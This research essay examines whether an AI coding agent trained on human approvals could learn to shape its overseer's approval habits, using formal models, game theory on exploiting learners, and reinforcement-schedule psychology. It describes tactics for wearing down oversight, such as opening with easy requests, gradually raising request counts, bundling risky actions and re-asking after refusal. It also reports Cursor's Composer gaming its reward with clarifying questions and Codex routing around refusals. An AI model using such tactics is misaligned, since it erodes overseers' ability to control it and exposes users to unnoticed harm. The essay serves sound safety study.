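# Whether an optimizing agent could learn to shape its human overseer's approval habits

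## Approval requests, reinforcement and the claim to be tested

A coding agent is an AI system that works on a software project over many steps, reading files, editing them, running commands and looking at the results. Some of these steps need permission from a person, the overseer. For example, Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which it asks before it runs a command or modifies a file. A developer can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day. The usual result is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users approve 97% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace manual prompts for new sessions on several of the company's plans.

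How an overseer answers a request may depend on the requests that came before it. If developers also train the agent on those answers, training could come to favor sequences of requests that teach the overseer to approve. Approval shaping occurs when an agent chooses, times or orders its requests in a way that makes the overseer more willing to approve later ones, and does so because training rewarded that effect. No published experiment appears to have tested for it directly.

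### From a request to a training signal

Suppose a developer has told the agent to repair a failing test. The agent proposes a command to install a package. The software around the agent holds the command and shows it to the developer, who can allow it, refuse it, or allow it and ask not to see such prompts again. The developer allows it, the command runs, and the agent continues with the output.

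The agent can learn from the click only if somebody records it and turns it into a number for use in training. Anthropic's announcement does not describe doing this with permission prompts. Other companies describe something close, which is training on users' reactions to an assistant's work. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues at Cursor, which makes a code editor, describe putting a version of their coding agent in front of users, collecting the users' responses as reward, and shipping an improved version as often as every five hours. GitHub announced in March 2026 that it would train on the outputs that individual users accept or modify, unless they opt out. It cited higher acceptance rates as a sign that such data helps, but those rates would also rise if users became more willing to accept suggestions.

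Some of these signals are very indirect. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which discusses training for the Qwen models, describes 125,528 task runs in which a second model labeled how engineers reacted to a coding assistant. An engineer who accepted a result and moved straight on to a new requirement was counted as approving it.

An agent's policy is the rule it uses to pick its next action in a given situation. In a coding agent, the policy is the language model. The reward is a number that the developers' system assigns to an action afterwards, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the average reward. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, gives a simple example from Cursor's autocomplete model, which receives 0.75 for a suggestion the user accepts, −0.25 for one the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance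 is p, showing the suggestion earns an average of 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25. The model therefore earns the most reward by showing a suggestion only when p exceeds 0.25.

That arithmetic takes p as given. Whether training can also favor actions that raise p for later suggestions depends on the credit horizon, which is how far into the future rewards still count toward an action's credit. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward plus later ones, each multiplied by a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, an approval ten steps later counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. Setting γ to 0 excludes later rewards entirely. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes this setting, called myopic training, as a safeguard. If an agent loses a little reward by pestering its overseer with a pointless request,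 but this makes the next twenty approvals more likely, myopic training credits the request only with the lost reward.

### Reinforcement in the person

Computer scientists borrowed the term "reinforcement" from the psychology of learning, where it means a consequence that makes the behavior before it more frequent. Positive reinforcement adds something, such as food for a rat or a passing test for a programmer, while negative reinforcement removes something unpleasant. SUNY Cortland gives the example of a child who picks up her clothes to stop her parents from nagging. An overseer's approvals may be negatively reinforced in much the same way, since approving makes the prompt go away. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

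A schedule of reinforcement is the rule that determines which responses are reinforced. Under partial reinforcement, only some responses are reinforced, such as when approving a command sometimes moves the work forward and sometimes produces an error. Extinction is the decline of a learned behavior after its reinforcement stops.

The agent's policy changes when its developers train it, and the overseer's habits change with experience on the job. Approval shaping would link these two learning processes, with the agent learning in training to influence the overseer's habits.

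"Shaping" has older meanings that can mislead. In psychology, it is a procedure developed by B. F. Skinner in which a trainer reinforces closer and closer approximations to a target behavior. An agent that began with trivial requests and worked up to serious ones would be doing something similar, but approval shaping covers other patterns too. In machine learning, "reward shaping" means extra reward that designers add to guide an agent, whereas in approval shaping the agent influences its overseer.

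### The claim as four conditions

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) raised this worry with a hypothetical assistant that regularly asks its user for a satisfaction score and learns to move the user "towards a disposition for assigning high ratings". The closest recent statement is in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), which describes a possible loop in which a tired overseer approves quickly, training treats the approval as success, and the system drifts toward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. That argument is mostly about how the agent presents its work. Approval shaping is a narrower claim about sequences of requests, and it holds only if four things are true.

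1. Approval depends on the history of requests. The same request must stand a better or worse chance according to what came before it. Records of real reviewers bear on this, as does laboratory work on how habits form and fade. In Anthropic's own test with paid testers, for instance, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.
2. The agent's choices alter that history. Experiments in which people or algorithms steered somebody else's choices are the main evidence, together with the design of the product. In Claude Code the mode and the permission rules settle which actions bring up a prompt, so the model affects the stream of requests only through the actions it proposes.
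3. Training credits earlier choices with later approvals. This is a matter for companies' descriptions of their training and for formal models, such as the one in which Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, let an AI system change the person who evaluates it.
4. The optimizer finds such sequences. An incentive can exist and go undiscovered because the pattern is rare, the signal is noisy or something easier pays better. Here the evidence is what systems trained on users' reactions have in fact learned.

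The third condition requires a credit horizon at least as long as the overseer takes to learn. The decline in Anthropic's test happened within a session, so training that credited an agent with everything up to the session's end could pick it up. Such training would mostly miss a habit that builds over months of code review. The horizon is even shorter in *The Verification Horizon*, where each reply from the engineer serves as a verdict on the assistant's previous round of work. Credit horizons may be getting longer, however. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer, Cursor's agent, now gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and they expect agents to work for several hours before a user judges the complete outcome. That judgment would, in effect, also cover every approval request made along the way.

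Software can also be designed so that early approvals make later ones more likely. *Hedwig* (2026) presents a tool that stores a developer's past decisions, scores new actions against them and silently approves those that score above 0.90. This is not approval shaping in the strict sense, because the overseer has not become more willing to approve, but an agent trained with such a tool in place would face a similar incentive.

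### Why no intention is needed

None of the four conditions requires the agent to have a plan, a motive or an understanding of the overseer. Policy gradient methods, which Cursor used to train its autocomplete model, let the policy act partly at random and then make the actions that led to high reward more frequent. If pestering happened to precede easy approvals, and the algorithm gave credit to actions that far back, pestering would become more common.

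Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, call an incentive *present* if a behavior would raise performance, *revealed* if the learner would pick up the behavior at better than chance rates given enough capacity and training, and *pursued* if the learner actually behaves that way. Once approvals count as reward, the first two conditions make the incentive present, the third reveals it, and the fourth is its pursuit. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) similarly treats incentives and intent as separate axes, alongside covertness and harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) adopts a definition of intent that requires only that the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how a behavior affects some objective, and approval shaping does not require even that.

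Cursor's Composer is a small example of how reward alone can change when an agent turns to its user. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it was not penalized for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, until Cursor's staff noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. No one has reported that the questions changed the users.

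### Other reasons for approval to rise

A log of clicks is not enough to determine why an overseer has become more lenient, because leniency can have causes other than approval shaping. P03, one of the 18 developers whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed, described three. P03 paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably several times, stopped caring about permission requests because they were all similar, and said there was no way to go through them all.

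The first is earned trust, a rise in approval justified by the measured quality of the agent's work. The quality has to be measured because P03's impression of reliability could have been wrong. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes something close to earned trust. It cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve automatically more often but also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to have moved their scrutiny elsewhere rather than given it up.

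P03's boredom with similar prompts is habituation, a weakening response to something met repeatedly, whatever causes the repetition. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approve more AI-written code as they gain experience with it, which fits habituation and well-founded trust about equally well. Approval shaping can also work through habituation. An overseer who goes numb to a flood of prompts has habituated, and this is also approval shaping if training favored the flood because approvals came more easily afterwards, but not if a fixed rule in the software produced it.

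Workload may also explain careless approval. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switch to "YOLO mode", which allows every action without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. An overseer who is only overloaded should become careful again when there are fewer requests, but one who has learned a habit probably would not.

Persuasion within a single request is the alternative explanation most likely to be mistaken for approval shaping, because training can reward it too. An agent might attach a fluent rationale to a bad command, and, as Mitchell and colleagues point out, a tired overseer may accept rationales as long as they are fluent. The effect is complete once the overseer approves the command. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish single-step reward hacking, where one undesired action earns high reward, from multi-step reward hacking, where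 at least two steps are each necessary and none is sufficient alone. Approval shaping is multi-step because it uses early requests that look harmless or even wasteful to win approval for a later one that the overseer would otherwise have refused. Myopic training removes the incentive for multi-step reward hacking but not for the single-step kind.

To establish approval shaping, one has to show that the overseer would have been less ready to approve if the agent had asked differently, and that the agent would have asked differently if training had not rewarded later approvals.

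### What the agent gets to choose

An agent influences the history of requests through five kinds of choice. The most obvious is frequency. The agent usually decides whether to do a job as one script with one prompt or as thirty small commands with thirty prompts. The second is timing. A request can come at the start of a session, after fifty others, or just before a deadline. One developer told Salerno and colleagues that with three hours left to deliver, "I'm not going to read anything."

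The order of requests matters because some are easier to approve than others. In the same study, 98% of developers who answered the survey's permission questions were more likely to grant read-only access, while 69% were less likely to let an agent delete files. An agent could therefore place many easy requests ahead of a hard one.

Bundling means putting several actions, or a risky action and a routine one, into a single request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the script contains. Users do not always approve larger bundles more often, however. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests.

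The last choice comes after a refusal, when the agent can drop the matter, rephrase the request and ask again, or look for a route that needs no permission. In a study by Salerno and colleagues, a developer refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and found that it eventually stopped asking and carried on with the work. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Asking again has the most obvious link to reinforcement. If the overseer gives in at the third attempt, the interruptions stop, and that relief may make the overseer more likely to give in next time.

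## When formal models say shaping approval pays

When an agent uses a request to make its overseer more likely to approve later ones, it gives up a request it could have used for the job. Approval shaping therefore benefits the agent only if the later approvals are worth more than the requests used to win them, and a small model makes that comparison exact.

### A worked example

An agent has ten slots, and in each one it can send the overseer either a small request or a large one. The overseer's habit of approving has a strength h, which starts at 0 and can rise toward 1. The overseer approves every small request, and each approval moves h a fifth of the way toward 1, from h to h + 0.2(1 − h). Large requests leave h unchanged, and the overseer approves them with probability 0.2 + 0.7h. The agent earns 1 for each approved large request and nothing for a small one.

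An agent that sends only large requests can expect 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 approvals. If it opens with k small requests instead, h rises to 1 − 0.8ᵏ, but only 10 − k slots remain for large ones. Three small requests work best, raising h to 0.488 and the chance of approval to 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.488 = 0.5416, so the other seven slots yield an expected 7 × 0.5416 = 3.79 approvals. A fourth small request would raise the chance further, but the six remaining slots would yield fewer approvals in total.

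| Small requests first | h | Chance for a large request | Expected approvals in ten slots | Discount factor above which the last small request pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.200 | 2.00 | – |
| 1 | 0.200 | 0.340 | 3.06 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.452 | 3.62 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.488 | 0.542 | 3.79 | 0.83 |
| 4 | 0.590 | 0.613 | 3.68 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.671 | 3.35 | 0.91 |

Small requests earn nothing here so that shaping approval is the agent's only reason to send them. If they also earned 1, the agent would do best by sending ten small requests and no large ones, which would be an easy way to collect reward but would not be approval shaping.

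The last column of the table covers a run that never ends, with the discount factor γ applied once per slot. Sending only large requests is then worth 0.2/(1 − γ). Sending one small request and then only large ones is worth 0.34γ/(1 − γ), which is more when γ exceeds 0.2/0.34, or about 0.59. At γ = 0.9, the best plan starts with four small requests and raises the agent's return from 2.0 to 4.02. A myopic agent (γ = 0) never sends a small request, because a small request is worth nothing to it and a large one is worth 0.2.

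A developer who loses files after approving a request may start reading the prompts again. Suppose a fraction q of approved large requests go wrong and each failure sets h back to 0. The advantage of shaping shrinks but doesn't disappear, because the agent can start rebuilding the habit with a single small request. The discount factor now has to exceed 0.59/(1 − 0.2q), which reaches only 0.74 even if every approved large request goes wrong. In that case, the best plan in the ten-slot version still yields 2.41 approvals.

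Bad outcomes discourage shaping more when they are unrelated to the agent's own large requests, because they can then wipe out the habit before the agent has used it. If the habit h is reset with probability d in every slot, a small request is worth making only when γ(1 − d) exceeds 0.59. For a very patient agent, small requests stop being worthwhile once resets occur in more than 41% of slots. For an agent with γ = 0.7, the threshold is 16%.

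Developers could also subtract a penalty c from the agent's reward for each bad outcome. An approved large request is then worth 1 − qc on average, whatever requests came before it. A penalty large enough for qc to reach 1 removes the incentive to shape approval, but it also removes the incentive to make any large requests.

### Robots that plan around trust

Roboticists have found the same pattern of doing easy things first in models fitted to data from people. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table while a person decided at each object whether to intervene. The robot received a reward of 1 for clearing a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass, a penalty of 9 for dropping the glass, and nothing if the person intervened. The researchers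 modeled trust as a hidden quantity that changes with the robot's successes and failures, used data from 222 online participants to estimate how it changes, and computed the best plan at a discount factor of 0.99.

The trust-building robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last. A comparison robot, which did not account for trust, started with the glass because it earned the highest reward. People intervened on the glass less often with the trust-building robot, by 31% in an online test and by 71% in a test with a real arm and 20 participants. The robot never failed in these tests, so it had earned people's trust.

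A robot that models how much a person trusts it will behave differently under a different reward. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the robot a 90% chance of failing with the glass, made the bottles less valuable and allowed it to fail on purpose. If the person seemed very trusting, the best policy for the team was for the robot to fail with the bottles, so that the person would take over the glass. An agent rewarded only for approvals would gain nothing by lowering trust.

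*Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2021) models someone closer to an overseer, a supervisor who decides whether to watch a robot, watches less as trust rises, and can stop a plan that looks wrong. The robot can follow the plan the supervisor expects or a more efficient one that the supervisor would not understand. With four levels of trust, the best policy under most settings was to follow the expected plan at the two lower levels and the more efficient plan at the two upper ones. Trust could rise even after a surprising plan if the supervisor had not been watching and learned only that the robot had reached its goal.

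This is harmless if the robot represents the task correctly, as the model assumes. Zahedi and colleagues note that this assumption can fail. They suggest heavily penalizing failures that happen while nobody is watching, so that the robot does not build more trust than it deserves.

### Incentives that myopic training hides

In the worked example, opening with small requests raises total approvals, so there is an incentive to do it. Krueger and colleagues would call this incentive present but hidden from an agent trained with γ at 0. In 2020 they built two very simple "unit tests" to check whether such an incentive stays hidden.

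In one test, a program predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each is most accurate. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is less accurate, but it removes the randomness from the other number at the next step, making later predictions easier. The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the agent's immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its next reward by 1. Always cooperating yields an average reward of 0 per step, compared with −0.5 for always defecting. A myopic agent should still defect, just as it should skip the small request.

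Learners passed both tests under ordinary training. Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations and frequent replacement, the learners often failed the tests by making the distorted predictions and cooperating with their future selves. The rewards had not changed, and γ was still 0 for each learner.

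The researchers give two likely reasons. Selection can act over a longer period than the training inside it, so it can favor learners that now benefit from their earlier sacrifices. It can also pick up a correlation, because an agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago and is receiving the benefit. The correlation can matter even without an outer loop of selection. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, mostly cooperated by the end of 10 of 30 runs with γ at 0, although only from a starting point that made this easier.

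A company runs an outer loop of this kind when it tries several versions of an agent on separate groups of users and keeps the one with the most approvals. In the worked example, a version that happened to open with three small requests would beat one that sent only large requests by 3.79 to 2.0. The company would keep the first version even if it had trained both myopically.

However, a learner may need some competence to find the strategy. In a simulated news recommender, population-based training made users' interests drift faster and further, but when recommenders were compared at equal accuracy, the extra drift appeared only above 60% accuracy. Rotating learners among separate environments largely removed the effect in the unit tests, but not in the recommender.

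### Rewards from a person who has changed

In the worked example, an approval earns 1 whether it comes from a careful overseer early on or a habituated one later. Carroll and colleagues examine what follows from counting rewards this way. A Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, consists of states, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a reward function. Their dynamic-reward version adds the person's cognitive state, θ (h in the worked example), which includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI system's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change θ.

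Developers who simply add up a person's reactions as they arrive are maximizing what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward:

R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₁(s₁, a₁, s₂) + … 

Here s is the state and a is the action, and the person judges each step according to their cognitive state at that step. Clicks on recommendations work this way, and clicks on permission prompts would too.

They illustrate the problem with Bob, whom a recommender system can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially values being shown conspiracy theories at −100, but once converted he values each further exposure at +100. The system breaks even after two steps, and over three or more it earns the most by converting him. A theorem generalizes the example to cases with two cognitive states, deterministic transitions, and irreversible influence. If the system can earn a higher average reward per step after influencing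 the person than it could ever earn without doing so, then every optimal policy over a sufficiently long horizon includes the influence, because the higher average eventually outweighs any one-time loss. An h that never resets meets the irreversibility condition, and the calculation with d shows how frequent resets can reverse the result.

Shortening the horizon removes this reason to influence people but can create another. Clickbait gets an immediate click but makes users think less of later recommendations. It is the best choice for a system that looks only one step ahead, whereas a system with a longer horizon would take the later harm into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A coding agent could similarly describe a risky command as routine. The developer would approve it, then stop believing the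 agent's descriptions after the command went wrong, but a myopic agent isn't rewarded for keeping the developer's trust.

Developers could score every request by the overseer's initial standards. That would remove the reward for raising h, but it would also ignore any trust the agent had earned since. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each either risks unwanted influence or is so cautious that the system may do nothing useful. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting how far a system may shift someone's preferences or beliefs, and optimizing only within those limits.

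The mathematics alone does not distinguish good influence from bad. Carroll and colleagues show that attaching a different story to the same numbers can make the influence seem welcome. Similarly, h could represent inattention or a justified belief that the agent is reliable.

### Exploiting a learner who keeps score

The overseer in the worked example forms a habit without considering what the approvals lead to. Game theorists have studied more careful learners. Over many rounds, a *no-regret* learner does about as well on average as it would have done by always repeating the best single action. Many standard no-regret methods are *mean-based*, meaning they nearly always choose the action with the best total payoff so far.

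*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) shows how to exploit that rule. A seller offers one item per round for T rounds. To the buyer, the item is worth 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. The best fixed price brings in T/4, but the seller can collect T/3 by giving the item away for the first half of the game and charging 1 in the second half. The free rounds give buying such a good record that the buyer later pays 1 even when the item is worth less. The buyer keeps doing this until the end of the game in rounds when the item is worth 1/2, and until two-thirds of the way through the game in rounds when it is worth 1/4.

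With a more elaborate schedule, the seller can obtain nearly all of the item's value. Braverman and colleagues prove that, for any ε > 0, the seller can get at least (1 − ε) × V × T − o(T), where V is the item's average value to the buyer and o(T) is a remainder that becomes negligible per round as T grows. In the example V is 1/2, so the seller can get close to T/2. The theorem assumes that the item's value is drawn independently each round from the same distribution, that the buyer is mean-based and will consider bidding more than the item is worth, that the buyer doesn't work out how the seller is planning ahead, and that the seller knows T.

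How much of this carries over to an overseer depends partly on how many choices the overseer has. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) compares a planner who exploits a learner with one who announces a fixed mix of actions and lets the other side respond as well as it can. The Stackelberg value is the most a planner can earn per round from such an announcement. In the long run, a planner cannot beat this value against a no-regret learner with only two actions, but can when the learner has three. In one of the paper's games the Stackelberg value is 0, yet a planner who plays one action for half the game and another for the rest earns about 1 per round against any mean-based learner.

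Even when an overseer can only approve or refuse, the Stackelberg value can itself be bad for the overseer. Suppose that approving a harmless request is worth 1 to the overseer, approving a harmful one is worth −1, refusing is worth 0, and the overseer cannot tell the two kinds apart. An agent can make slightly less than half its requests harmful, and the overseer will still do best by approving everything. The theorem only means that the agent could not gain more by ordering its requests more cleverly.

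Real overseers often have a third option, such as reading the code before deciding or telling Claude Code to stop asking about a type of command. The protection that comes from having only two actions also assumes the learner faces the same game every round. In the auction example, the buyer had only two possible bids, but the seller could still exploit the buyer because the item's value kept changing.

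Exploitation can continue after the rewards stop. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) considers an employer who pays a mean-based worker for successes. In one example, the employer pays slightly over two-thirds of each success's value for half the game and nothing afterwards. The worker drops to a less demanding effort level but keeps working until the end, because the earlier pay still counts in favor of working. The employer earns 5/12 per round, compared with 1/3 under the best fixed contract. This advantage shrinks sharply if the employer does not know when the game will end, and an AI agent often cannot know how long a session will last.

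A better learning rule removes this opportunity. No-swap-regret learners also check, for each action they have taken, whether replacing it with another action every time would have done better. An overseer would do this by asking whether refusing would have been better in the cases they approved. Deng and colleagues prove that a planner cannot beat the Stackelberg value against such a learner, however many actions the learner has.

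Finding the best way to steer a learner is also hard. In *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners*, Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can get within a certain fixed loss per round of the best sequence in every game, even when it knows the learner's rule. This worst-case result doesn't rule out training finding a simple strategy by chance, such as starting with easy requests.

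### The missing learning rate

The learning rate in the worked example, a = 0.2, is invented, and the result depends on it. With N slots, opening with a small request benefits the agent only if a is greater than about 0.29/(N − 1), which is 0.03 for ten slots and 0.003 for a hundred. An agent that sends hundreds of requests and gets credit for all of them could therefore still benefit from building a habit that forms slowly in its overseer, but an agent trained on short sessions would not.

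None of these models includes a measured value of *a* for someone answering permission prompts. Anthropic's finding that testers blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session is consistent with a rising *h*, but it does not isolate the effect of easy requests. Long-term records of code review are also hard to use because *Habituation at the Gate* offers workload as a third explanation for rising approval, besides trust and habituation.

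People may not follow the assumed rule. When Chen and colleagues compared models with and without an effect of trust on interventions, the trust model fitted only slightly better (log-likelihoods of −153.37 versus −156.40), and participants varied widely. A different rule can even reverse what an agent should do. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a robot that assumes distrustful people will do the opposite of what it recommends. The robot's best policy was sometimes to lower a person's trust to exploit that reaction. If frequent small requests annoy overseers and make them stricter, *a* would be negative, and an agent trained on their approvals would learn to ask less often.

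## What laboratory work on reinforcement schedules and extinction predicts

In the worked example, each easy approval strengthened the overseer's habit of approving, and a bad outcome could eliminate it. Psychologists have tested similar assumptions since the 1930s by rewarding a simple action, then changing or stopping the reward and counting how often the subject repeats the action. Much of this work used pigeons and rats, but some used people. None of the experiments described here involved permission prompts, so any prediction about approvals is an inference from experiments with levers, buttons and slot machines.

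### The four basic schedules

Skinner came upon reinforcement schedules because he was running out of food pellets. He began rewarding only the first lever press after each minute, instead of every press, and was amazed to see his rats press more. Ferster and Skinner's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (1957) draws on over 70,000 hours of recorded behavior, mostly from pigeons pecking a key. Ratio schedules reward an animal after a certain number of responses, while interval schedules reward the first response after a certain time has passed. The number or time can be fixed or vary around an average.

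| Schedule | What earns the reward | Typical pattern | Possible counterpart in approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Every tenth response, for example | Fast runs with a pause after each reward | Each job takes ten approved commands |
| Variable ratio | A varying number of responses, ten on average | Fast and steady | About one approved command in ten solves the problem |
| Fixed interval | The first response after a set time | Slow after a reward, then faster and faster | Test results arrive every ten minutes, and the next approval puts them to use |
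| Variable interval | The first response after a varying time | Slower and steady | A colleague's work arrives at odd times, and the next approval puts it to use |

According to Nevin and Grace's *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000), variable-ratio schedules usually produce much faster responding than variable-interval schedules. Ratio and interval schedules produce different behavior even when each response has the same probability of reward (*A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval schedules*, 2018).

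These patterns in response rate probably tell us little about overseers. A pigeon can peck at any time, but an overseer can approve only when the agent asks, so the agent sets the pace. The overseer can still become more or less likely to approve, and faster or slower to do so.

The agent has some control over the ratio because it can split a job into more or fewer commands. Ferster and Skinner warn that an animal used to a reward for every response may stop responding if the experimenter moves it straight to a fairly large fixed ratio. By analogy, an agent that went from one prompt per job to thirty overnight might provoke the overseer into refusing or switching it off, while one that increased the number gradually might not. They also describe an "adjusting" schedule, in which the ratio rises or falls after each reward depending on how quickly the animal started responding again. An agent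 that sent more prompts to overseers who answered quickly would be using a similar schedule.

### What an approval earns

The consequences of an approval follow different schedules. Approving always closes the prompt, sometimes moves the work forward, and occasionally causes harm, which may appear much later or never come to the overseer's attention.

Closing the prompt is negative reinforcement, and it reinforces good and bad approvals equally. Suppose a developer approves a command that copies a password into a log file. The prompt disappears, the tests pass and nobody opens the log, so the developer learns the same thing as from a good approval.

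Refusing closes the prompt too, but if the agent then asks again, approving buys a longer stretch of quiet than refusing does.

An overseer's habit of approving requests would be completely extinguished only if approving stopped ending the interruption, but in ordinary permission software, approving a request always ends it. When a series of approved commands fails, the overseer loses only the reward of progress. If the commands cause harm that the overseer doesn't notice, both rewards remain, so extinction may not begin.

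The overseer may not learn much from visible harm either if it is rare. If one approval in 100 causes harm that the overseer notices, there is still a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of seeing none in 50 approvals. People who learn from experience also tend to give rare events too little weight. When they choose repeatedly between losing 1 point for certain and a one-in-twenty chance of losing 20, they start out preferring the certain loss but switch to the gamble after fewer than five rounds with feedback. One explanation is that people rely on small samples of their experience, and a sample of five gambles contains no loss 77% of the time. An overseer faces a similar choice between the small, certain effort of reading a request carefully and the small chance of a larger loss from approving it unread.

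### Why occasional rewards can outlast constant ones

Behavior that was rewarded only some of the time often continues longer after the rewards stop than behavior that was rewarded every time. This is the partial reinforcement extinction effect. Van Fleet (1963), in *Resistance to extinction and rate of lever-pulling in human subjects*, reports that Jenkins and Stanley found it consistently in 17 studies they reviewed in 1950, six of them with people.

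The best-known early experiment on people's expectations is Humphreys's from 1939, which Gore (1966) describes in *The Effect of Contingency on Expectation of Reward in Selective Learning*. Before each trial, 78 people wrote down whether they thought a light on the right would follow a light on the left. It always did for 24 trials, and then never did for 12. The same people then went through a second series, in which the right-hand light came on in a random half of 24 trials and in none of the next 12. By the end of the first 24 trials, 98% of guesses were that the light would come on. Once the light stopped, such guesses took three trials to drop to 10% in the first series and nine in the second.

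The design had two weaknesses. Everyone went through the constant series first, so Humphreys could not separate the effect of the schedule from that of the order. Detambel pointed out the second in 1950. When the light stopped coming on, anyone who guessed "no" was right every time, so the experiment rewarded a new answer as well as withholding reward for the old one. Detambel replaced the guesses with two keys, one of which turned on a light. When neither key worked any longer, people shifted only to choosing between them at random, and they did so somewhat faster if the correct key had always worked before. The schedule still had an effect, but much of the speed of the change Humphreys saw had come from rewarding "no".

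An overseer who refuses a command seldom finds out what the command would have done. If Detambel was right, approvals would decline faster if overseers could see that their refusals had prevented something.

In one experiment in the 1950s, Lewis and Duncan had people play a machine by pushing one button in each of four columns and pulling a lever. When a player won, a disk dropped into a tray, but the buttons they pushed had no effect on whether they won. Different groups won on 0%, 11%, 33%, 67% or 100% of nine trials, and players rated how strongly they expected to win before each trial. Groups that won more often had higher expectations. After the wins stopped, the group that had always won lost its expectations fastest and gave up soonest.

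Lewis and Duncan used a modified slot machine that paid out on either 25% or 100% of eight plays, after which people could stop whenever they liked. Those who had won on 25% kept playing longer. The same pattern held for people who had only watched someone else play or heard the plays described, as long as they received a reward each time the player won. A developer might similarly learn what to expect from an agent by watching a colleague approve its requests, especially if the developer also benefits from the work.

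*Why are Some Games More Addictive than Others* (James, O'Malley and Tunney, 2016) reports a more recent version, in which 122 people played a simulated slot machine that paid out on 30% or 70% of gambles. They could gamble or skip on each trial. After a player had won £10, the machine stopped paying without warning for 50 trials. Players used to the 70% machine gave up much sooner. According to the regression, they gambled about a quarter as often during those 50 trials as players used to the 30% machine when trials were ten seconds apart, and a little under half as often when they were three seconds apart.

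The two groups also differed in how much practice they got. A win paid 20p on average and a loss cost 3p, so players needed around 256 gambles to reach £10 on the 30% machine and 76 on the 70% machine. The extra practice may have contributed to the result, although Lewis and Duncan found that longer training made people give up sooner. Players also gambled more often on the 70% machine while the machines were paying.

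A behavior that is rarely rewarded may never become established, so making rewards rarer does not always make a behavior more persistent. Van Fleet describes an experiment by Grant and Schipper in which people learned to blink at a light that came before a puff of air. Once the puffs stopped, the blinking lasted longest when the puff had followed the light on 50% or 75% of trials, and faded faster after 25% or 100%.

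### How long a losing streak has to be

Much of the effect follows from simple probability. If approving has always moved the work forward, even one failure is new, and three in a row are a clear sign that something has changed. If approving has worked one time in four, three attempts in a row have a 42% chance (0.75³) of all failing even if nothing has changed. The chance of an unbroken run of failures drops below 5% only when the run reaches eleven.

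| Share of approvals that pay off | Chance that three in a row fail | Failures in a row needed for a chance below 5% | Payoffs normally expected over that many approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.6% | 3 | 2.25 |
| 50% | 12.5% | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 42% | 11 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 73% | 29 | 2.9 |

*Affective–associative two-process theory* (2017) describes one account in which extinction depends on how many expected rewards have failed to arrive, regardless of the number of responses. The last column is consistent with this. Whenever rewards are partial, a 5% test requires between two and three missing expected payoffs, but at a 10% success rate the overseer has to approve 29 requests to reach that number.

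Other explanations differ over what the person or animal has learned. Humphreys thought that people who are rewarded irregularly come to expect a reward after a failure. Lewis complained that this could explain every result in the field: "There seems no way of disproving it." According to the discrimination theory, the effect occurs because extinction is hard to tell apart from training. *Gradual extinction prevents the return of fear* (2013) supports a version of this theory. It cites a simulated learner that shows the effect simply because it uses the time since its last reward to infer whether it is in training or extinction.

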